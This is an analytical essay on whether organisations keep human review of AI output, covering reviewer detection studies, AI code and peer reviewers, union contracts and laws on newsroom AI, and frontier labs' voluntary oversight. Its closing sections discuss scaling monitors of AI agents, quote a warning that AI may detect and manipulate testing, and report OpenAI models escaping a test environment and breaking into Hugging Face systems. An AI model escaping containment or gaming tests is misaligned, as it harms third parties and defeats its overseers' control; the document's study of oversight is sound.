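Seeing the AI's answer can make a reviewer less useful. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where a firm would most want a human check. The model got 76 of them wrong. When participants saw the model's top two answers, their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly and by 5 points, which could be chance, on the questions it had answered wrongly. A firm could ask reviewers for their own answer before showing them the AI's, but then checking would take about as long as doing the work.

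AI assistance doesn't necessarily stop reviewers from missing serious errors. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study of expert programmers in which reviewers who received AI-written comments found more minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time.

### Why people miss rare errors

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how often there was one. People missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

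Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people can distinguish targets from other objects about equally well whether targets are rare or common, but want stronger evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare. This shift was large and similar in professionals and novices. It may be somewhat smaller than the published average, because small studies tended to report the biggest shifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most missed rare targets to mind wandering.

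A better AI system can therefore lower both the number of errors and the share of them that reviewers catch. Suppose a publisher releases 1,000 articles a week, its AI makes a serious error in 8 percent of them, and its editors catch 80 percent of those errors. The AI makes 80 errors, and 16 reach readers. A better AI reduces the error rate to 3 percent, but the editors now see so few errors that they catch only 60 percent. It makes 30 errors, and 12 reach readers. The AI's errors fall by 63 percent, but the number that reach readers falls by only 25 percent.

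The lower detection rate can also change whether the publisher keeps its editors. If a review costs $20, as in the earlier cost example, and the publisher pays for $1,000 of the harm from each error, then at the 3 percent error rate a review is worth $24 if editors catch 80 percent of errors and $18 if they catch 60 percent. In the second case, the publisher would save money by dismissing the editors. It would then release all 30 errors, nearly twice as many as it did with the worse AI.

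Some kinds of error are much rarer than errors in general. Players of a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. An editor who often corrects awkward wording but almost never sees an invented quotation may also be more likely to miss the quotation.

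Adding reviewers may not reduce misses. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) pooled the judgments of several people labeling the same cases. Pooling usually reduced misses, but it did not in one experiment where 10 percent of cases were positive. Each person was already missing more than half of the positive cases, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

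Psychologists have found few reliable ways to help people catch rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried several. The only one that increased detection was mixing in short periods when targets were common and telling people whether they had answered correctly, but it also increased false alarms. In an experiment reported in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could go back and correct a hasty answer. An editor with a long queue may not have time to reread an article and make such corrections.

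None of this evidence comes from editing, and most of it comes from tasks that involve searching images. Finding a false statement in fluent text may depend more on knowledge and less on attention, so the effect could be larger or smaller for editors.

### Choosing what people check

If people can't check everything carefully, a firm would want them to check the items most likely to be wrong. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested how much checking a firm could skip by using AI tools. The tests covered six kinds of document work that financial firms do, such as extracting the terms of an investment fund and reconciling account balances. Each of four AI models did every task in three ways, three times per way.

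In the plain version, the model only did the task. A firm using it would have to review all of the output, even though about 96 percent was correct, because nothing distinguished doubtful answers from safe ones. In another version, the model had to cite a source passage for each answer, state its confidence, and decline to answer when the document didn't support one. Reviewers could then start with the least confident answers. Ahuja set a confidence cutoff using half of the cases and applied it to the other half. Reviewers needed to check 49 percent of the output to keep the remaining errors below 1 percent of all answers, and errors stayed below that limit in 17 of 20 configurations.

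The last version added self-verification, in which the model reread its work against the source and corrected it. This reduced the share of answers people had to check to 44 percent but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version. Ahuja describes it as the only version that broke the error limit. That overstates the difference, because the limit held in 16 of 20 configurations, one fewer than without self-verification. Ahuja doesn't explain the extra failure. Self-verification did not make the answers more accurate, so having people check fewer of them may have let more errors through, or the difference may be chance.

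Ahuja tested no human reviewers, and calculated the 49 percent figure as if reviewers catch every error in the answers they check. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 answers, 52 of them wrong, and 10 of the errors are in answers that nobody checks. If reviewers catch 44 percent of the other 42, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, they miss about 24. About 34 errors then get through, or 3.4 percent of all answers, compared with 1 percent if reviewers caught every error in the answers they checked.

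On the other hand, sorting by confidence makes errors more common among the answers reviewers check. In this example, 8.6 percent of those answers are wrong, compared with 5.2 percent of all answers, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

Sorting outputs by the tool's confidence works only if that confidence helps predict which outputs are correct. When the models summarized real financial filings, their stated confidence barely helped distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. A newspaper that uses AI to summarize its articles might therefore have no safe way to decide which summaries can go unread.

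### How much AI reviewers catch

The newest tests of AI reviewers are serious evidence for replacing some human checking. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source software projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of them before the code was added to the project, and the rest were found later. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer identified 71.9 percent of the bugs, at about $3 per review. Five months earlier, the figure was 47.7 percent with an older model. The best model in the test already has a successor.

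Yang and colleagues report a human detection rate of 50 percent, but that rate results from how they chose the bugs, so it isn't evidence that AI is better than people. Their more useful findings are that the AI caught 64.2 percent of the bugs that had escaped human review and 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had found. If the same people had reviewed the code after the AI, they would have added only the remaining 20.4 percent of the bugs they had found. In the earlier cost example, that would reduce the value of a review from $30 to about $6, which is less than its $20 cost.

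This is probably the best evidence that a firm could reasonably dismiss human code reviewers, but the result may not apply to every firm. The AI did much worse on two large private codebases, partly because fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. Human reviewers were also better at spotting problems that would make code hard to maintain. The test didn't count false alarms, although the best reviewer made about six comments per change, which someone has to read.

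Three other tests from November 2026 show how much the results depend on the task:

- Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three models 90 code changes that had all passed a standard set of tests. By a stricter standard, 55 were wrong.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers.
- *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) had a coding agent judge 300 short programs, 157 of which had bugs.

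| Test | Errors caught by the best AI reviewer | Correct work wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 72% | Not measured |
| Shen and colleagues | 55% | 9% across all models and settings |
| Litvak | 71% | Not measured |
| *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* | 100% | 18% |

Shen and colleagues deliberately used mistakes that ordinary tests miss, so an AI reviewer might do better than their 55 percent on typical work. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may also have required something that the original request did not. The reviews cost about nine cents each on average with the most expensive model. The reviewer with the perfect score in the last row also rejected nearly a fifth of correct programs, which creates a lot of work for whoever has to sort out the rejections.

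AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 82 percent of one type of planted error, "general issues," in astrophysics papers and 84 percent in machine learning papers. Two systems designed for reviewing machine learning papers found less than 3 percent of planted errors of all types. A firm that replaced its editors with a bad AI reviewer could let nearly all errors through while its records showed a review for every item.

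A firm under cost pressure could reduce the intensity of AI review as well as human review. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer caught 32 percent of the defective drafts when it could look up one fact, 48 percent with three lookups and 100 percent with nine. Shen and colleagues found that their best model accepted 67 percent of wrong changes at its low effort setting and 45 percent at its high setting.

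People still notice some things that AI reviewers rarely mention. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of the instruction files that programmers write for AI agents. In 78 percent of cases where a person and an AI had both reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the AI had missed. People commented more than AI reviewers on what was missing, out of date or unnecessary, and less on formatting. The comparison counts only concerns that people raised, so it leaves out any problems that the AI found and people overlooked. But Litvak found a similar weakness in AI reviewers, as all seven errors that no AI system caught were omissions he had created by deleting information from a paper.

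In small tests in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how much a reviewer had to know about specialist fields such as insurance or aircraft maintenance. But AI has an advantage in work that people tend to skip. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, and several praised the AI for examining the code behind a paper when the human reviewers hadn't.

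### Whether AI reviewers miss the same errors

An AI reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the AI it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This similarity could offset part of the benefit of using a better AI reviewer.

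Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much the overlap matters. They had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept shares *p* and *q* of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then the share that both accept is

*p* × *q* + *r* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)).

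Suppose one model checks another's work and each accepts 20 percent of false claims. If their errors are unrelated, only 4 percent of false claims get past both. Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. At that correlation, 9.8 percent get past both. A checker from another family lowers the correlation to about 0.26 and the share to 8.2 percent. A checker from the same family that accepts only 10 percent of false claims lowers the share from 9.8 to 6.3 percent.

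In this example, a firm gains more from a more accurate AI reviewer than from one made by a different company. The measured benefit of mixing model families was small and inconsistent. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method but rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. Gorbett and colleagues tested models on judging fixed claims and noted that errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another wrote.

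Litvak's results are more encouraging for firms that use several AI reviewers. His best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together caught 93, so they often missed different errors. But a firm that pools their findings also has to check every false alarm that any of them raises, and Litvak didn't count false alarms.

### When AI agents review each other

Firms can also have a team of AI agents do a project and check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a manager agent and eight programmer agents that built software for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a safety goal and a cost goal and could not meet both. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases that the team's software caught was 59 percentage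 points lower than for software built by a single agent using the same model. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap for that model was only 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by assigned reviewers, by the other programmers and by the manager. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked better, but the results varied between models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

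Teams seem to have done worse than single agents because each agent kept to its own part of the project. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. On the sepsis task, these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. A firm could therefore have AI review every component and still release an unsafe product, unless someone is responsible for the whole product and has the power to change it. The experiment used only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

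### From short tests to daily work

Reviewers may catch fewer errors at work than in experiments. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment worked for about an hour and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy, whereas many reviewers work all day under quotas that reward speed. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of the ratings that experts checked were wrong. If errors are much rarer in daily work, the low-prevalence effect suggests reviewers will miss a larger share of them.

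Other differences may lead experiments to understate how many errors reviewers catch at work. Caruso and colleagues found that the low-prevalence effect was stronger when people learned after each answer whether they were right, which seldom happens at work, so some experiments may exaggerate the effect. Experienced reviewers can also question the author, look up a fact or recognize a mistake they have seen before. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones AI makes.

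Firms could measure how many errors their own reviewers catch by planting known ones. A publisher might add 20 flawed articles a month to its editors' normal queue, count how many they catch, and remove any they miss before publication. It could give the same articles to an AI reviewer to compare the two on its own work. It could also vary the time editors get per article to measure how many more errors they miss when rushed.

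## Contracts and laws that require human review

A firm can dismiss its reviewers even if they catch most errors, unless a contract or law requires it to keep checking. So far, union contracts at news organizations have imposed this requirement more directly than legislation has. The fullest test of such a contract took place at Politico, an American political news company with the same owner as Bild.

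### The Politico arbitration

The PEN Guild, the union for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. The contract requires Politico to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing an AI tool that would materially affect journalists' duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI it uses in newsgathering must also meet the company's ethical standards and have human oversight, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025).

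The union accused Politico of breaking these terms with two products. One of them, "Live Summaries," put AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate near the top of the homepage without an editor reading it first. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants," which Politico's stylebook bars. According to PEN Guild (2025), Politico removed errors quietly instead of following its usual correction process.

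The other product, Capitol AI Report-Builder, went live in March 2025. It gave paying subscribers 500-word policy reports that cited Politico journalists' articles, again without editorial review. Some reports described Roe v. Wade, the abortion ruling the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still being law. Others contained made-up lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

Politico argued that the newsroom's contract did not cover the report tool because its engineers had built it, according to TokenRing (2025). It also called the products experimental, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Neither website is a strong source. If the argument about engineers had succeeded, a publisher could have avoided its duty to review AI articles by having another department publish them.

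The arbitrator heard the case in July 2025 and ruled for the union on November 26. He found that Politico had given the union neither notice nor a chance to bargain, and had published without the required oversight. According to AI CERTs, he reasoned that summarizing live events is newsgathering no matter which department runs the software. He wrote that AI was "the clear winner" if speed was the goal, but that AI as Politico had used it could not yet match people's accuracy and reliability.

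*Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published 'glaring errors'* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and editor in chief, John Harris, told staff they respected the decision and would keep their commitments under the contract. By May 2026, after months of talks, Politico had agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and never revive Live Summaries, according to PEN Guild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

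### Why the union could enforce the contract

The contract's wording helped the union because whether Politico gave 60 days' notice is a question of fact that doesn't require judging an article's quality. "Human oversight" is vaguer, but no editor had read the output at all, so the union didn't have to prove how much reading would have been enough. It would have had a harder case if Politico had paid someone to glance at each report and approve it.

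It might still have won that case, because the contract also held AI to the newsroom's ethical standards. The arbitrator could compare the summaries with the stylebook and the facts. A rule about the finished work is harder for a company to satisfy than a rule that requires only a sign-off, which it can meet with an empty approval.

The union also had the right to complain, and its members had good reason to, because the reports cited their work. They knew the newsroom's rules well enough to recognize a breach. A subscriber who received a false report could cancel but could not enforce the union's contract. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, the PEN Guild's parent union, says that newsrooms can change their own AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists*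 (2026). The same was true at McClatchy until its journalists won back the sentence on human review that the company had crossed out.

The remedy was effective but slow. The arbitrator ordered the two sides to bargain within 60 days, according to AI CERTs, and Politico gave up the tools in the talks that followed. The union's bargaining strength therefore mattered as well as the ruling. The agreement came about 21 months after the union filed its first grievance in August 2024.

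The agreement also covers only those two products. Politico is now testing a service that gives energy subscribers access to its reporting inside Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, according to Editor and Publisher's *POLITICO begins testing MCP linking its energy journalism to AI tools*. A Politico editor probably won't read a chatbot's answer before the subscriber does, and it is unclear whether the contract's oversight rule covers those answers. A rule requiring oversight also doesn't set the number of people available to do it. The PEN Guild put its membership at over 270 journalists in December 2025 and over 225 when it announced the shutdown, without explaining the difference.

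An arbitrator's ruling binds only the parties to the contract, so other unions have to negotiate their own terms. Employees of the Philadelphia Inquirer, for example, approved a three-year contract with limits on AI, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and few of them are programmers, so most companies that replace junior staff with AI will never face a case like Politico's.

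### How New York's bill lost its review requirement

A law could cover newsrooms that have no union. Early versions of New York's FAIR News Act would have required a human employee with editorial control to review AI-created news content before publication, according to its sponsors' statement on the New York State Senate website. The legislative record in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8962B* (2025) shows that the first two versions had sections on AI oversight and workplace protections, but the final version has neither.

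The bill that the legislature passed in June 2026 would require a label on news that is "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" by AI. A newspaper could therefore dismiss all its editors and publish unread AI articles, as long as it labeled them. The state attorney general would enforce the law, with penalties of $1,000 for a first offense and $5,000 for later ones, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08451* (2025).

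One exemption comes closer to rewarding human work, though it favors rewriting over checking. According to NYPIRG's *Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate of Hundreds of Bills* (2026), the label would not apply to content eligible for copyright registration. US copyright protects only what a person has created, so an editor who substantially rewrote an AI draft might free it from the label, but one who spent two hours checking it and found nothing to change probably would not.

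The Senate passed the FAIR News Act 53–7 and the Assembly passed it 130–1, according to The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until December 31 to sign or veto it, and she had not acted by November 4. Later that month she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI platforms warn users about inaccurate answers. She said it covered even artistic work and might raise constitutional problems, according to Campbell's *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

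Press-freedom groups make a similar objection to the FAIR News Act. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argues that the state would be dictating what news organizations publish, and that a court could halt publication of unlabeled material. A law that set rules for how newspapers edit would probably face at least as much opposition. A union contract avoids this objection because the publisher agrees to it.

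### Europe's exemption for reviewed articles

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act encourages human review of AI-generated text but does not require it. Publishers must label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2026). The rule has applied since August 2, 2026, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

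According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text. A spelling or grammar check does not count. If AI materially changes the text after a person has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood (2026).

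How much review this rule produces depends on how much publishers dislike the label. In the earlier example, a review that cost $20 was worth only $12 to the publisher when 2 percent of drafts had serious errors, so the publisher cut it. If a label would also cost the publisher $10 per article in lost readers, review is worth $22 and the publisher keeps its editors. If readers get used to labels and that loss falls to $5, review is worth $17 and the publisher drops it. McClatchy's decision to remove an automatic AI disclaimer suggests that some publishers see a cost in labels, though nobody has measured it for this rule.

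Article 50(4) has little effect on the other two industries. It covers text that a fairly large number of unrelated people can read, so a chatbot's private reply to one customer and a company's internal code would normally fall outside it.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a reviewer who can't refuse an output would not meet that standard.

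Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them days before the deadline. They will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain both articles. The delay applies to organizations that use the systems as well as those that make them (Data Protection Report, 2026).

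Even after those dates, news articles, routine customer service and most software will fall outside the high-risk category. But the category includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers, which probably covers AI that scores support agents' calls. A European call center might therefore have to assign a person to oversee that AI, but not to oversee a chatbot that replaces the agents.

### Requiring outside inspection instead

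A law can also let a company choose its own checks but require someone else to inspect the results. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law does not cover a newspaper or call center that only uses such a model, but the same approach could work for them.

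A publisher that runs 1,000 AI articles a week, or 52,000 a year, would pay $1.04 million a year to have them all reviewed at $20 each. Auditing 500 randomly chosen articles at $100 each would cost $50,000. If the auditor found serious errors in ten of them, the publisher's true error rate would probably be between 1 and 3.7 percent, which is precise enough to discredit a claimed rate of 0.5 percent. But if the true rate were 2 percent, 1,040 faulty articles would have reached readers during the year, and the audit would have stopped none of them.

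In tests by Yang and colleagues, an AI reviewer caught most of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. A law that requires a person to read every code change would make a company keep paying for human review even where an AI reviewer catches more errors. Inspection, through an audit of released errors, would let the company switch to AI review and show whether quality suffered.

Auditors have their own conflicts of interest. If a company chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, the auditor has a reason to avoid offending it. An employee who reviews articles depends on the company even more, so may find it harder to delay a release.

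### Whether required review becomes a formality

Many critics doubt that requiring human review achieves much. A company can comply by having someone approve hundreds of items a day, with no time to read them and no real power to reject them. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people generally can't do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies offer false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

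A nominal reviewer can also end up with the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. An editor who must approve 300 AI articles a week is in that position. McClatchy's contract with its unions in Idaho and Washington offers some protection by barring the company from disciplining members for a chatbot's mistakes.

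The experiments on reviewers partly support Green. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made a good AI system's decisions worse, and the experts in *EduPanel* objected to fewer than half of the planted errors. However, much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Required review is more likely to work for facts than for forecasts, because a reviewer can verify a fact. For example, an editor can phone a brewery and ask whether it is closing.

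A hurried check can also be better than none. Suppose a publisher releases 1,000 AI-written articles a week without human review, and 50 of them contain serious errors. If a new law leads the publisher to add a quick skim that catches 40 percent of these, and the publisher changes nothing else, 30 faulty articles get out instead of 50.

Green is concerned that requiring human sign-off could encourage riskier uses of AI. Suppose the publisher had used AI only for sports results and weather, with an error rate of 1 percent. Reassured by the new sign-off, it starts to publish AI articles about medicine, with an error rate of 8 percent. The skim still catches 40 percent of the errors, but 4.8 percent of the medical articles are published with one. Green would therefore require governments to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that people can actually oversee it, before they use it. A similar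 rule for publishers would require a trial before they published any AI articles about medicine.

### Making required review harder to fake

A rule could set a minimum amount of reviewing time. California has required hospitals to keep a minimum number of nurses per patient since 2004, and a similar ratio could apply to reviewers. But a ratio of editors to writers would fail once AI replaced the writers, because a publisher with no writers would not have to employ any editors. A minimum time per article would be better. At 20 minutes each, an editor could approve 120 articles in a 40-hour week, so a publisher with 1,000 articles a week would need more than eight full-time editors. But this rule would require as much time for a football score as for medical advice, and an editor could leave an article open for 20 minutes without reading it.

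Before anyone acts on a match from certain high-risk systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the AI Act will generally require at least two qualified people to confirm it separately.

Records of reviewers' decisions would help to detect approvals given without real review. If 2 percent of a publisher's drafts contain serious errors and an editor catches 60 percent of those, the editor should stop or correct about 12 drafts per 1,000. An editor who approves 1,000 in a row without a change is almost certainly not catching errors at that rate, unless the drafts are far better than the publisher believes. An editor who knows that managers count corrections could make a few trivial ones, so the records would have to include what changed.

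In February 2026, the Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists (2026) objected to a working group's proposal that publishers document their human review to qualify for the Article 50(4) exemption. They argued that the rules would be hard to follow in practice, interfere with editorial freedom and undermine journalists' exemptions in data protection law. A union contract that required such records might raise fewer worries about press freedom, because the publisher would have agreed to it, but the records could be just as hard to keep.

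The most direct safeguard is to measure how many errors reviewers catch. Airport security services already test screeners by projecting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags. A contract could require a publisher's editors to catch at least 60 percent of planted errors each month. The publisher should not choose all the errors itself, because it could plant obvious ones. The union or an outside auditor could supply some of them. The publisher should also bear the penalty for a low score. If editors were punished for missing errors in articles they had four minutes to read, the test would create the same crumple zone that Elish describes.

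## What the evidence means for oversight that firms choose to provide

Contracts and laws protect only a small part of human review, so most of it lasts only as long as organizations choose to pay for it. Many plans for AI safety depend on the same choice. The companies that build the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, promise to test and monitor them, and largely decide for themselves how much of this to do. If firms tend to cut optional review, these promises may be fragile. The argument has four steps:

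1. Many safety plans rely on organizations keeping people who check what AI does and can stop it.
2. Checking costs money and time.
3. When checking is optional and other people bear part of the harm from errors, a firm has a reason to do less of it.
4. Voluntary oversight will therefore weaken as AI output grows.

### Testing the argument

Safety plans rely on people, but not mainly on people who read everything an AI system produces. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers of monitoring, followed by a human response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems.

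Human time still limits such a system. Suppose a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, and its monitors flag one in a thousand. At ten minutes per alert, the company needs about 21 people working eight-hour days. If the agents take ten times as many actions, the company needs about 208 people. It could instead keep the same 21 and set the monitors to flag one action in ten thousand, which would cut the share of actions that people review without eliminating any jobs.

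Checking is also expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A $100 million training run would therefore cost $120 million. Delay can cost even more if a rival releases its model first.

Other people would bear nearly all the harm from the worst risks, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

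The conclusion, however, is too broad. Higher output doesn't make a review less worthwhile if the error rate stays the same. Oversight weakens because reviewers' hours are harder to increase than output, and because each review is worth less to the firm as errors become rarer.

Catalini and colleagues call today's reliance on a human in the loop unstable. In their model, AI needs continual maintenance to stay in line with human aims, and a fixed amount of human oversight eventually becomes inadequate as AI does more work that people can't afford to check. But they also expect verification to become a company's most defensible advantage, since customers will pay for results they can trust. Voluntary oversight should therefore weaken most where it depends on human time and customers can't tell whether it took place.

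### How closely frontier oversight resembles editing

Monitoring AI agents at work resembles editing, because there are many items, each is cheap to produce, and serious errors are rare. Testing a new model before release is different, because a company releases few models and each is expensive. Spending $20 million on tests would add 2 percent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, whereas a $20 review makes a $2 AI draft eleven times as expensive. An AI company therefore has little reason to cut pre-release tests to save money, though it may cut them to save time.

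Dangerous actions by a frontier model may also be harder to catch than a newspaper's mistakes. People tend to miss rare targets, and a serious act of sabotage could be far rarer than the targets in Wolfe's experiments. An AI system might also hide what it is doing. Anthropic's policy warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing." If so, a company that planted known errors to test its reviewers could overestimate how many real errors they catch.

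On the other hand, AI developers have reasons to keep human review that don't apply to a local newspaper. If a model attacks another company's computers, its developer can lose customers and attract regulators. Anthropic (2026) notes in explaining its policy that California, New York and the European Union have started to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Outsiders can hold a company to its published plan, but publishing one doesn't guarantee that the company will have enough people to carry it out.

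AI developers also hire people specifically to work on safety. Under Anthropic's policy, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or release models, and staff can report violations anonymously. The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. At McClatchy, journalists needed a union to get comparable protection. But Anthropic employs the officer who reviews its decisions, and it can change the policy.

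### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. It committed the company to pause development and release if a model reached certain capabilities before the company had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment.

The policy gives competition as the reason. The overall risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace." The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

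Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had found it hard to tell whether a model had passed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most quick tests, but longer studies remained inconclusive and took so long that stronger models were available by the time they ended. Governments had acted slowly. Some safeguards for future models, such as protection against the most capable state hackers, might also be impossible for one company to achieve.

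An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

This closely fits the prediction that rivals make voluntary restraint hard to sustain. But the change was to a promise about the future and doesn't show that Anthropic reduced the checking it was already doing. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. Earlier versions also had a clause that let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor failed to match them, so the old commitment was weaker than many people thought.

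The old commitment may have discouraged honest assessment. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Meta's product teams have a similar conflict of interest when they classify the risk of a feature they want to launch.

Version 3.0 kept two conditional promises to delay. Anthropic would delay a highly capable model if it had a clear lead and couldn't yet make a strong case that the model was safe. It would also delay if all its competitors at the frontier had strong safeguards and its own were weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, when Anthropic would lose the most by delaying.

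Williams and Freund came to view the change more favorably, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. They would rather have a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't follow. They worry, though, that some of the 11 other companies that adopted similar policies will weaken theirs without adding transparency. Anthropic had revised its policy four more times by July 8. A company can revise a voluntary policy to strengthen it as easily as to weaken it, but readers have to keep checking which version applies.

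### Why OpenAI added monitoring

OpenAI's actions in 2026 are better evidence that a company will restrain itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, then added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring limited access.

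That July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a different and then unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in its safety framework. The company halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources toward safety as well.

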